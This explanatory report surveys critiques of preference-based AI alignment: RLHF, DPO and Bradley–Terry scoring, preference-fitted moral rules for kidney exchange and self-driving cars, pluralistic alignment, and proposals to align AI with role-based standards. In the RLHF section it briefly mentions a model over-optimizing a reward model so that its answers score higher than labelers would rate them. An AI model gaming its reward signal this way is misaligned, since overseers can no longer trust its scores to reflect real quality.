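# Critiques of preference-based AI alignment: missing context, changing preferences and lost diversity

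## How preference-based alignment works and what it assumes

A large language model learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. That writing contains rudeness, errors and bad advice alongside good answers, and a model that predicts well can reproduce any of it, so prediction alone does not make a good assistant. Alignment means making an AI system act as people intend. In preference-based alignment, one family of methods for this, developers find out what people prefer, usually by asking them to choose between two options, and then train the system to produce it.

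Companies that build AI assistants use preference-based alignment to shape how their models answer. Researchers in machine ethics have used it to turn surveys about moral dilemmas, such as which of two patients should get a kidney, into rules that a machine can apply. Both groups use nearly the same statistics and face nearly the same criticisms. Critics say that the method ignores the situation in which someone made a judgment, treats a single answer as permanent, and excludes minority views.

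### From a comparison to a behaviour

The standard method for aligning assistants is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used it to make its InstructGPT models. OpenAI started from GPT-3, a model that only continued text, and changed it in three stages. The request "Please suggest a drink", with coffee and tea as the possible answers, can illustrate these stages. The example comes from *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024).

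The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good answers to sample requests, about 13,000 in OpenAI's case, and the model learns to copy them. Suppose that afterward our model suggests coffee half the time and tea the other half.

Next, the developers draw several answers from the SFT model and ask a paid labeler to compare them. OpenAI's team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, which is efficient because a ranking of nine gives 36 pairwise comparisons. Say that 100 labelers compare our two drinks and 70 choose coffee.

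Nobody can label every answer the model might ever give, so the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the labelers' choices. It reads a request and an answer and produces a single number. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

Here x is the request, y₁ and y₂ are the two answers, and ≻ means "is preferred to". The left side is the probability that a person who sees x prefers y₁. The score of answer y to request x is r(x, y), and exp is the exponential function, which turns any score into a positive number. Only the difference between the two scores affects the result. For the formula to give a 70 per cent preference for coffee over tea, coffee's score must exceed tea's by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Scores of 0.85 and 0 give the same probability as scores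 of 100.85 and 100. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labelers' recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula.

In the last stage the language model practises. It answers requests, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The developers do not let it chase the score without limit. They maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

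where π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model, normally the SFT model from which the training began. E[r(x, y)] is the expected reward, meaning the average score over requests x and over answers y that π gives to them. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. To compute it, one takes answers drawn from π and averages ln π(y | x) − ln π_ref(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability that π gives answer y to request x. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. The number β, which the developers choose, sets the price of moving away.

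The choice of β can change which model training favors, even when the labelers' answers stay the same. Suppose coffee has a score of 0.85 and tea a score of 0, and the reference model suggests each half the time. A model that suggests coffee 70 per cent of the time has an expected reward of 0.59 and a divergence of 0.08. One that always suggests coffee has a reward of 0.85 and a divergence of 0.69. Each model's total is its reward minus β times its divergence. If β is 0.1, the totals are 0.58 and 0.78, so training favors the coffee-only model. If β is 1, they are 0.51 and 0.15, so it favors the mixed model.

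OpenAI added the penalty because a reward model only approximates the labelers' judgments. A language model trained too heavily to maximize the reward model's score will produce answers that score higher than the labelers would rate them.

The method worked as its designers had hoped. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's in 85 per cent of comparisons. They even preferred a version with a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to GPT-3. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of the many later variants, describes the three stages as the canonical approach.

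The best-known variant is direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). DPO removes the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of each winning answer relative to the losing one. It keeps the Bradley–Terry formula and the pull towards a reference model, so most criticism of RLHF's assumptions also applies to it.

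### From a survey to a decision rule

In the other branch, people choose between described cases, and a statistician fits a utility function to their choices. This function gives every outcome a number, higher for better, and a system applies it to new cases.

*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) applies this approach to organ transplants. In a kidney exchange, patients who are medically incompatible with their willing donors trade donors. An algorithm looks for the set of trades that gives the most transplants, but several sets can tie. To find a principled way to break ties, the researchers asked 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, which facts about a patient ought to count. Age, health-related behaviour and general health ranked highest. The researchers then described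 hypothetical patients who were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major illness. These combinations make eight kinds of patient and 28 possible pairs, and a new group of 289 people judged all 28.

Freedman and colleagues then fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the 8,092 choices. They wrote the formula as p₁/(p₁ + p₂), with p in place of exp(r). The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank has a score of 1. The same patient with skin cancer scores 0.24, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in remission scores 0.003. In simulated exchanges that used the scores to break ties, patients with the highest-scoring profile found a match nearly twice as often as patients with the lowest-scoring one.

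Scores of 1 and 0.24 predict that about 81 per cent of choices will favour the first patient. They do not mean that the public values the first patient's life four times as much as the second's. Aware of this, Freedman and colleagues reran the simulation with evenly spaced scores in the same order. The matches hardly changed, so in this tie-breaking role only the order mattered. The researchers also presented the study as a proof of concept, and said that a real exchange would need doctors, patients and policymakers to help set the weights.

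A much larger and more familiar example uses data from Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and asks whom it should spare. Its makers wanted to learn how people judge such cases. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used some 18 million comparisons from 1.3 million people on the site to automate the judgment. They modeled each voter's preferences from features such as the victims' number, age and species, then merged the individual models into one. When the car meets a dilemma, the merged model supplies a distribution of rankings over the available outcomes, and a voting rule picks the winner. They reserved this step for cases that no technical escape or legal rule could settle.

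They also proved that, with their kind of merged model, all the common voting rules accept the outcome with the highest typical utility, so the system only has to find the top score, much as in the kidney study. There is a separate dispute over whether choices between strangers sketched in a few details can guide a real car at all.

### What both branches take for granted

Both branches give each option a single score, record little about the circumstances of a judgment, collect preferences only once, and treat many people's answers as if one person had given them. Each of these simplifications has drawn its own critique, and each applies more to some systems than to others.

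A single score implies that all the qualities of an answer trade off on a common scale. It also rules out cycles. Someone might choose coffee over tea for its strength, tea over juice for its warmth, and juice over coffee to sleep better, and no three scores can reproduce that pattern. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), which argues that preferences are the wrong target for AI altogether, objects that people may hold values they cannot or will not put on one scale. It grants that a single score is reasonable in narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people make such trade-offs willingly.

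The reward model does receive some context, because its score is r(x, y), where x is the whole request. If the user writes "it is 11 p.m. and I can't sleep", coffee can lose. The model lacks whatever the request leaves out: the user's purpose, the setting, and who the labeler was. Ouyang and colleagues at one point asked OpenAI's labelers to mark outputs as potentially harmful, but dropped the question because the labelers could not see where a customer would use an answer and had to guess too much. A toxic sentence, for example, is harmful in a chatbot but useful to someone building a toxicity filter. Gaps of this kind are the starting point for the charge of context-blindness, which is that developers apply judgments to situations for which nobody made them.

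The surveys asked people for their preferences only once, since each participant in the kidney study saw each pair a single time. This is only partly true of assistants. Ouyang and colleagues point out that a developer can collect new comparisons on the improved model, fit a new reward model and train again, as often as the budget allows. But these comparisons are between new answers, so they don't by themselves show whether a labeler would repeat last month's choice. Lambert's lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, from a course on RLHF, lists ways in which real preferences violate the theory behind a single reward score, starting with drift during and after labeling. A harder part of this critique of the static-preference assumption is that the AI may itself change what people want.

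Pooling different people's choices hides more information than any other part of the mathematics. A 70 per cent vote for coffee could come from a crowd in which everyone mildly prefers coffee, or from 70 committed coffee drinkers and 30 people who never touch it. The Bradley–Terry model gives both crowds the same scores. Raheja and Pochhi cite a result that choices between two answers cannot reveal hidden types of annotator, and that rankings of three or more are necessary. In OpenAI's data, labelers agreed about 73 per cent of the time, but because of cost most comparisons had only one labeler, so a real division of opinion looked the same as a mistake.

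The kidney study has the same feature. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) notes that an algorithm built this way will always favour the top-ranked kind of patient over the next in a tie, although some respondents chose the other way. Noothigattu and colleagues partly avoid this problem by modelling each voter separately before merging the models. Critics of pooling argue that minority views disappear, either in the merged score or later, when training pushes the model towards whatever scores highest.

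Pooling labelers' preferences lost little, however, in a test on everyday requests from OpenAI's customers. Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of labelers outside the training groups with 69.6 per cent accuracy, against 72.4 per cent for those within them. This result is weaker evidence about divisive questions, or about people unlike the labelers, who were mostly English-speaking contractors in the United States and Southeast Asia. Ouyang and colleagues said that they had aligned the model to a particular group, and that no system can match everyone's preferences at once.

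### Three things called "collapse"

People debating minority views use the same word for different things. Xiao and colleagues coined "preference collapse" to describe a trained model giving almost no probability to answers that a real minority prefers. For example, an assistant shows preference collapse if it never suggests tea even though 30 per cent of people want it.

Output diversity loss, which many researchers call mode collapse, means that a model gives more similar answers to the same request than it did before preference training. It can occur without any loss of diversity in values. An assistant that suggests coffee 70 per cent of the time and tea 30 per cent, always in the same two sentences, is monotonous but still gives tea drinkers their share. An assistant that praises coffee in a thousand different ways and never mentions tea would be rated more diverse by a test that counts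 distinct wordings. Rafailov and colleagues list preventing mode collapse among the purposes of the KL penalty, but a penalty that preserves varied wording does not guarantee that each opinion keeps its share.

"Model collapse" usually refers to a different problem, the degradation that can occur when developers train new models on text written by earlier models. It can happen without any preference data and is outside the scope of this report.

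### Three ways to be pluralistic

If dropping minority views is a fault, we need to know what a model should do instead. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) gave three definitions that many later papers have adopted.

An *Overton-pluralistic* model presents all the reasonable answers to a question in one response. The name comes from the Overton window, the political science term for the range of opinions the public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant share of the population would agree with it. If a user asks for a drink, the model offers coffee and tea and perhaps says who each would suit. Someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, and deciding badly produces false balance.

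A *steerable* model takes up a requested perspective and represents it faithfully. If a user says that the guest is a tea drinker, the model suggests tea. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also treats personalisation as a form of steerability, in which the perspective is a single user's values. Developers must decide which perspectives to permit, and defining a perspective too broadly, such as that of a whole nation, can lead to stereotyping.

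A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 70% of that population would answer "coffee" and 30% "tea", the model gives those answers in the same proportions over repeated runs. This suits researchers who use a model in place of survey respondents, and it is the easiest of the three to measure because the model's answers can be compared with a poll. It is clearly flawed as a rule for an assistant because, as Rafailov and colleagues observe, nobody wants a model that asserts a misconception in half of its answers just because half of all people believe it. Sorensen and colleagues make a similar point about harmful opinions, which such a model would express as often as the population does.

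A model can meet one of these aims and fail another. An Overton-pluralistic assistant might return the same even-handed paragraph every time, and score badly on output diversity while leaving nobody out. A model that always says "coffee" by default fails the distributional test but may still be fully steerable. A finding that training "reduces pluralism" therefore means little without knowing which kind the researchers measured.

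### How much of today's training the critiques reach

The three-stage recipe is now one part of post-training, which covers everything that happens after a model has learned to predict text. In the talk *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026), head of the non-profit Trillium Labs, divides post-training into supervised fine-tuning, preference training, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the last of these, a program checks the answer, for example by confirming that a sum is right or that code passes its tests. Large-scale reinforcement learning became the main part of post-training with DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025. Some 2026 recipes train a set of specialist models and then use them all to teach a single model.

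The judgments also no longer come only from human labelers. Rafailov and colleagues describe systems in which a language model produces the comparisons and people supply only a written rubric. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model criticises its own answers against written principles, revises them, and then trains on the revisions. According to Lambert, current reinforcement learning relies heavily on language models as graders wherever no program can check the result. A comparison need not involve taste, since a developer can pair a correct solution to a mathematics problem with a wrong one and label the correct one as preferred.

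The critiques barely apply to the part of training that teaches a model to prove theorems or repair software. They apply to tone, advice, taste, and moral and political questions, where, as Lambert says in a lecture, there is no right answer. They still apply when an AI does the grading. Giving the AI written principles partly answers the complaint about missing context, because the principles state a standard that a labeler's click leaves unstated. But using a grader that returns a single number still assumes that one number is enough, and a rubric still reflects the views of whoever wrote it.

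Outsiders can only estimate how much of a model's training these critiques apply to. Lambert reproduces figures from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that put post-training and reinforcement learning at 55 per cent of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in the last quarter of 2026, up from 5 per cent in early 2024. The figures do not separate preference training from the rest. Preference training could have a large effect even if it used little computing, since a short stage of training can set a model's manner and opinions. The companies seldom publish their labeling instructions, and Lambert's lecture describes the link between preference data and a model's behaviour as largely unaudited. In *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* (2026), Lambert writes that researchers have barely begun to study how developers form a model's personality and how that affects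 safety and trust.

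## The case for replacing preferences as the target

Developers could try to fix the simplifications in preference-based alignment by recording more about the circumstances of a judgment, asking the same people again later, or using different scores for different groups. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think these fixes leave the main mistake in place, which is treating preferences as the target of alignment. They regard a preference as evidence of what a person values, and they want developers to align an AI with standards that suit its job.

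### Four theses and how common they are

They call the position they oppose "preferentist" and divide it into four theses:

1. People act, at least approximately, to satisfy their preferences, and a utility function can represent those preferences.
2. A rational agent maximises expected utility. It multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by the outcome's probability, adds up the results for each action, and takes the action with the highest total. Developers should design and analyse AI systems by this standard.
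3. Aligning an AI with one person means making it satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
4. Aligning an AI with many people means making it satisfy their combined preferences as far as possible.

A researcher can hold one of these without the others, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think most alignment methods assume at least two. RLHF, for instance, treats a labeler's choices as a rough attempt to maximise some hidden reward, and pools the choices of many labelers.

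Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, examined how widespread such assumptions are. They started from four influential papers, including the one on InstructGPT, and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They ranked these by citations, dropped the ones that mention value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Two of the researchers read each paper and answered 13 questions about it, such as whether it defined "value". They found that 79 per cent of the papers neither defined nor described values. Preferences stood in for values in 82 per cent, while 9 per cent relied on principles, and 91 per cent named no particular group of people whose values the AI should follow.

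Some of this is unsurprising, because papers that cite the founding work on human feedback are likely to use human feedback. The 82 per cent therefore describes one large branch of alignment research, and only up to 2024. The readers also disagreed a good deal. They reported overall agreement of about 85 per cent, but the rates they list for each question average about 70. They agreed 86 per cent of the time on whether a paper used preferences or principles, 75 per cent on whether it defined value, and only about half the time on whether it treated values as fixed. The first result is therefore reasonably solid and fits what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say about current practice, but whether that practice is a mistake depends on their argument.

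### How a preference leaves out the reason

A preference is mathematically an ordering of two options. The ordering doesn't show whether someone would choose the higher-ranked option, would enjoy it more, or judges it to be best all things considered. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that people construct these orderings, often on the spot, by applying their values to the options. Predicting how a person would judge a new pair of options, in a way that the person would endorse, therefore requires knowing those values.

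*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from a public dataset in which a user typed a nonsense complaint about a "flurk" in a "glooben". In one reply, the model apologised for not speaking the language and asked the user to rephrase in English. In the other, about twice as long, it named the two words it didn't understand and asked what they meant. The labeler chose the longer reply. The dataset also includes written reasons, and the labeler had written that the short reply came across as snarky and dismissive. From the choice alone, one would guess that the labeler wanted more detail.

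With enough data, a reward model might still distinguish between the two explanations, but it would need examples in which short, friendly answers beat long, rude ones. The problem is worse for requests unlike any in the data, where the two explanations lead to different answers and nobody has labeled an example.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think, for two reasons, that it would not be an adequate repair to score each answer on several values, such as helpfulness, honesty and tone, and add up the weighted scores.

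One is that values are usually "thick" concepts. Philosophers call a concept like "preferable" thin because it only ranks one thing above another. A thick concept, such as "helpful", also describes the thing it evaluates. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a later paper that shares two authors with the first, gives the example of a student who asks an assistant for the answers to a take-home exam. To decide whether supplying the answers would be helpful, one has to work out what the student is trying to achieve and whether the answers would further it. Someone who only wants to pass and someone who wants to learn chemistry may send the same message. Surface features of the reply, such as its length or politeness, don't settle the question, so a single "helpfulness" score conceals most of the judgment involved.

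The other reason is that some values may be incommensurable, meaning that they can't be measured on a common scale and added up. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a person who can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country with material security and no political freedom. This person may be unable to say which is better, but that doesn't mean the two are equally good. If they were exactly equal, adding a thousand dollars to the offer of moving would settle the choice, and for many people it wouldn't.

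No utility function can reproduce this pattern. If having no preference between two options means they have equal utility, then staying (D) has the same utility as moving (S) and as moving with the extra money (S⁺), so u(S) = u(S⁺). But the person prefers S⁺ to S, which requires u(S⁺) > u(S). Giving each option two scores, one for freedom and one for security, would work better. If D scores (9, 2), S scores (2, 8) and S⁺ scores (2, 9), then S⁺ beats S because it is better on security and no worse on freedom. Neither beats D or loses to it, because D is better on freedom and worse on security. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list rewards with several components among the tools that could represent such gaps in preference.

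A well-known defense of expected utility is that people with gaps in their preferences can be exploited. Our migrant has no preference between S⁺ and D, so might swap S⁺ for D, and later D for S, and end up a thousand dollars poorer for nothing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply, following Thornley and Petersen, that people can avoid this "money pump" by never accepting an option worse than one they have already turned down. Having given up S⁺, the migrant refuses S. This rule makes choices depend on earlier ones, and Gustafsson, who has given the fullest version of the money-pump argument, holds that rational choice should not depend on the past in this way. The dispute is therefore about that principle, and it is hard to see why a person who takes account of what they gave up should count as irrational.

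Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest replacing the single utility function with a three-stage model of human decisions. The person first evaluates the options by each value separately, then weighs the values against each other as far as the situation allows, and finally decides using a ranking that may leave some options uncompared. They offer this as a proposal for research and report no test of it.

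### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI should meet the standards appropriate to its role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. If preferences derive from values, a broader target would be an AI that does what is morally right, or what humanity would want after ideal reflection, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that anyone knows how to put such principles into practice.

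They sketch what this ideal might include. A good assistant admits when it is unsure what the user wants, and doesn't assume that a preference from one setting holds in another. It helps the would-be migrant understand the options and leaves the choice to them. It gives the user's lasting values some priority over their immediate request, which matters for the student with the exam, and lets those values develop without manipulating them. It also takes account of other people, so it might try to dissuade a user who wants to hurt someone in anger, and might refuse to help. The assistant still has to learn what each user prefers, but the standards determine what it does with that knowledge.

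When an AI affects many people, the traditional approach is to add up their preferences, and its main theoretical support is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that every person and the AI all obey the axioms of expected utility, that everyone shares the same beliefs about how likely each outcome is, and that the AI prefers x to y whenever everyone does. The AI's utility function must then be a weighted sum of everyone's:

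U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Here Uᵢ is the utility function of person i and wᵢ is that person's weight. The migrant has no utility function, so the theorem doesn't apply to a population that includes such people. Even where it applies, someone has to justify the weights.

Adding up preferences can also measure the wrong thing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a case where most users say they would enjoy a model that generates copyrighted short stories. Those answers may fairly measure how much users would enjoy the model, but they leave out the legal and moral claims of the copyright holders. A standard negotiated among everyone affected could give the copyright holders a veto. Negotiating standards this way is a form of contractualism, the view that moral and political principles get their authority from the agreement of the people who live under them.

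Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that RLHF is already closer to their proposal than its usual description suggests. OpenAI asked its labelers how well an answer followed the user's instructions and whether it was truthful and harmless, not whether they would personally enjoy it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call these "goodness-of-a-kind" judgments, and the background discussion in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adopts the same reading. On this account, a machine learns an approximate version of a standard from the labelers' choices. People have misdescribed RLHF, and it can still be useful under a better description.

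The new description has practical consequences, even if the training algorithm stays the same. Counting all labelers equally is defensible if they are reporting their tastes, but if they are estimating whether an answer is harmful, some can judge better than others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that when most labelers fail to notice antisemitic tropes, a majority vote will approve answers that contain them. They suggest recruiting the people whom a harm would affect most directly or, where disagreement is serious, giving all the weight to the person who objects most strongly. A developer who treated labelers' choices as simple preferences would have no reason to do either.

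### What form the standards should take

AI companies write their standards in plain text when they train a model on a constitution, but Edelman and colleagues think that plain text is too loose. Suppose the text tells the model to be helpful to users, and the student asks for the exam answers. The model could supply them to help the student pass, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. All three fit the instruction. The model has to interpret "helpful" in each new situation, and nobody can verify beforehand that it will do so consistently. Plain text also lets in things that aren't values. People asked for their values often give political slogans, such as "Family Values", which may express loyalty to a side more than any considered view.

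This verdict is harsher than the one two of the same authors reached a year earlier, when Zhi-Xuan and colleagues counted constitutions, including those written with public input, among the methods "already taking steps" in the right direction. Edelman and colleagues say that a line from one such public exercise, "The AI should be fun", cannot be applied meaningfully across different situations and people.

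They propose "thick models of value" instead. These would restrict what can count as a value without specifying which values to hold, much as a grammar restricts what counts as a sentence. A model might exclude anything, such as acquiring wealth, that people want only as a means to something else. It might require a norm to be based on what some community actually practises, or require a value to prove useful from many people's points of view. It might also admit a new value only if it improves on an older one, for example by explaining when honesty should give way to tact.

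Their main example is Moral Graph Elicitation, a method that their co-author Klingefjord developed with others. A language model interviews people about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Someone may begin with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible". The model asks what they would pay attention to when choosing a response. People who began this way mentioned things like whether the girl could talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then compare pairs of values and judge whether a person would become wiser by moving from one to the other in that situation. The researchers combine these judgments into a graph and look for the values that rank as wisest. Unlike a count of votes for and against, this gives people who disagree about abortion something they can discuss.

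Other critics doubt that anyone can specify the structure of a value in advance. In *Nothing Comes Without Its World* (2024), Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues draw on feminist epistemology, which studies how people's social position affects what they know. They argue that values are "situated" and vary in three ways. People interpret the same value differently, so a remark blaming immigrants for a country's problems is hate speech to some and political opinion to others. The way to serve a value also depends on the setting. If fairness requires protecting the worst-off, a bank's priority should be to avoid approving loans that people can't repay, while a hospital's should be to avoid missing an illness. People also rank values differently, for example when free speech conflicts with protection from abuse.

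Standard labeling captures little of this. In a hypothetical case from the same paper, a labeler under acute stress is shown two replies to a request for advice on stress and chooses the comforting one over the practical one. The developers record the choice but not the mood, and the model learns that comfort is better in general. Even if such moods balance out over thousands of labelers, the average could still suit neither the user who needs comfort nor the one who needs a plan. Arzberger and colleagues propose that both labelers and users record their reasons and circumstances, and that the system adapt during use.

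The critics of preferences disagree about what should replace them. Edelman and colleagues want values with enough structure to guide an AI in situations that nobody foresaw. Arzberger and colleagues think it may be impossible to define a value concretely and universally before a situation arises. Smart and colleagues argue that even recent work on pluralistic alignment remains rooted in economics. They recommend anthropology, which treats values as products of life in a particular society, but they leave open how a developer would turn an anthropologist's account into training data.

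### Who settles the standards

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that society will have to decide collectively what makes a good assistant, and they want "all relevant stakeholders" to negotiate the standards. They mention democratic bodies and wider participation in design, but don't say which body should make the final decision. At present, a company that trains an assistant on a constitution or a labeling guide can set these standards itself.

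Proponents of replacing preferences with agreed norms have several answers to the worry that people won't agree. An AI could follow the norms people would agree on if they negotiated, without an actual negotiation. Where a system hardly affects anyone but its users, each group of users can have its own norms. Where systems endanger others, the parties have reason to agree at least on minimum safety rules. And agreeing on a few norms should be easier than agreeing on how to rank every possible outcome. This last point is persuasive for self-driving cars, whose role is fairly well defined. But an assistant that gives medical, political and romantic advice has a much vaguer role, and people could disagree about what makes a good assistant for the same reasons they disagree about values.

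In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) asked 12 researchers to keep diaries of occasions when a language model's response didn't fit the situation, then brought them together in four workshops. One participant had asked for publications on movements against slavery and received mostly American material. Another, planning a study related to mental health, was troubled when the model advised involving people in the middle of a crisis. All the participants used the model as a research assistant, yet the groups emphasised different things: reliability, a plurality of views, care for vulnerable people, and sustainability. They sketched tools such as a map of where an answer's material comes from and sliders for competing values. Some participants thought the right response to a bad fit was to stop using the model, and one had no interest in learning prompting tricks.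 The team recruited through its own academic networks and did not train a model, so the study is best read as a source of ideas, though it does show that naming a model's role leaves much of the standard it should meet undecided.

People might also agree on bad standards. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, also reject preferences as the target but distrust negotiation, because parties with harmful values may write those values into the result. Where bribery is normal, for example, people might want an assistant that helps them manage the payments. Kazeev and Phan would set minimum standards that no negotiation could lower. An AI should aim at competence, within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and people could settle other trade-offs as they liked. But this only changes what people have to agree on, since someone must still choose and interpret the minimum standards.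 Kazeev and Phan defend their choice as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want, but that also appeals to a kind of preference.

Preferences also come back into the original proposal. People can't negotiate standards unless they prefer some to others. The bargaining theory that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope to build on usually describes each party by a utility function, which they reject as a full account of a person's values. An AI that follows hypothetical agreements would also have to predict what each party would accept.

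Preferences still play a smaller role, though. The parties compare a few standards for a known purpose, and they can ask each other for reasons. On the stricter versions of contractualism, a standard is legitimate only if nobody could reasonably reject it, so a large majority in favour isn't enough. This differs from adding up preferences, but it depends heavily on who decides what is reasonable. I think the strongest form of the view concerns what developers should ask people and how they should use the answers.

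### What researchers have built and measured

Edelman and colleagues themselves describe thick models of value as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. Their best figure comes from Moral Graph Elicitation, where 89 per cent of a representative sample of Americans agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win. This is encouraging on the question of legitimacy, but it measures how participants felt about the procedure, and the method stops before anyone uses the winning values to generate or select a model's answers. The method also relies on pairwise comparisons, as RLHF does, though participants judge which value is wiser rather than which answer is better.

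Bell and colleagues went as far as training models, in a study comparing two ways of producing a constitution from public input. In the existing method, a language model guesses at principles that would explain people's choices between answers. In the new one, it draws principles from the reasons labelers wrote for their choices, and adds others from survey responses about how AI should behave in general. Labelers' reasons mostly concerned direct and correct answers, while the survey responses had more about tone, fairness and safety. Bell and colleagues explain that labelers have few occasions to mention safety when the model already behaves safely.

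People who read both constitutions strongly favoured the new one, for themselves and for general use, and rated it more coherent, more pluralistic and better grounded in morality. The test cannot isolate the value of recording reasons, because the survey responses were also available for writing the new constitution. The researchers also judged the new constitution partly by asking which document people preferred. Models trained on the two constitutions performed about equally on standard benchmarks, although answers from the model trained on the new one emphasised ethics, safety and non-discrimination more.

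## The case for keeping preferences as evidence

People can often tell a good answer from a bad one without being able to say what makes it good. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give this as a reason why developers moved from writing rules to collecting judgments. The best reply to critics of preferences also starts from this ability. Even if an assistant is supposed to live up to a role, someone has to judge whether its answers do, and someone has to settle disagreements about the role. Defenders of human feedback can accept that a click on the better of two answers records little. They think the remedy is to collect and use such judgments better, starting by deciding what each judgment is for.

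### What a labeler's judgment is for

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three purposes for annotation: extension, evidence and authority. Suppose a user asks an assistant for the lyrics of a popular song, and the assistant reproduces them, including the slurs. The developer asks 100 labelers whether the reply is harmful, and 30 say yes.

Under extension, the labelers stand in for developers who don't have time to judge every answer themselves. Each labeler should say what the developers would have said, and the developers can overrule any verdict they disagree with. On this view, either the 30 labelers have misread company policy or the company has explained it badly.

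Treating preferences as evidence assumes that labelers know something developers don't. If the question is whether a reply would actually hurt people, the 30 per cent who disagreed with the majority may be right. Coyne draws on standpoint epistemology, which holds that often only people in the relevant position can foresee a harm, so a majority vote could discard the best testimony. If the question is what the community finds offensive, the 30 per cent is part of the finding, and a developer who records the reply as simply "harmless" misreports the community's view.

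If the labelers have authority, their verdict gives the developer a reason to change the model even if the verdict is wrong, much as a law binds people who voted against it. Coyne doubts that a lone labeler could have this authority. A group might acquire it if the developer recruits a random, representative sample of the public and agrees in advance to follow its verdict. The 30 are then a losing minority, and what the developer owes them is a question of fairness.

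The purpose also determines how a developer should run the exercise:

| Purpose | Whom to recruit | What to ask about the lyrics | Is agreement among labelers a sign of quality? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developers would | Does this fit company policy? | Yes |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge or experience | Given what you know, would this hurt anyone? | Yes |
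| Evidence about community views | A representative sample, or good judges of local opinion | Would most people here find this offensive? | No |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the assistant be able to say this? | No |

Several familiar criticisms therefore apply only to some uses of labelers. Under extension, labelers don't need to resemble the public, and Coyne would expect people similar to the developers to do best. Under authority they do, because being representative is their only claim to decide. For evidence about harm, a wide range of experience matters more than correct proportions. Removing labelers who often dissent is sensible quality control if they are supposed to copy the developers, but in a survey of the community it leaves out minority views that should be counted. Coyne thinks some of the damage to minorities comes from developers using this kind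 of quality control when they need a survey.

Missing context is a problem whether labelers' preferences are treated as evidence or as the decisions of a group with authority. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that labelers estimate how good an answer is for its kind, which fits the evidence model, but labelers who cannot see where an answer will appear give poor evidence. If the group instead has authority, it would be making a rule for situations it never considered.

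Developers have often mixed these purposes. OpenAI's researchers wrote of InstructGPT that "we are aligning to our preferences", which is extension, and they generally turned away candidates who agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time. But they also asked candidates how well they could identify speech that is sensitive for different groups, which suggests they wanted knowledge they lacked. They told labelers to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" but didn't specify by whose standard. Coyne suspects such instructions partly explain why labelers so often disagree. Survey researchers have found that small changes in a question's wording can substantially change people's answers, and Coyne calls for more studies of how instructions affect labelers. A more serious danger is that a company could advertise its labelers as experts or representatives but overrule them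 when it likes, and so appear to share responsibility with them when it has not.

Evidence and authority can be combined coherently. For example, people accept a jury's verdict partly because juries tend to find the truth and partly because the court picked the jurors at random. Combining authority with extension is incoherent, because a group that the developers have trained to agree with them has no independent standing.

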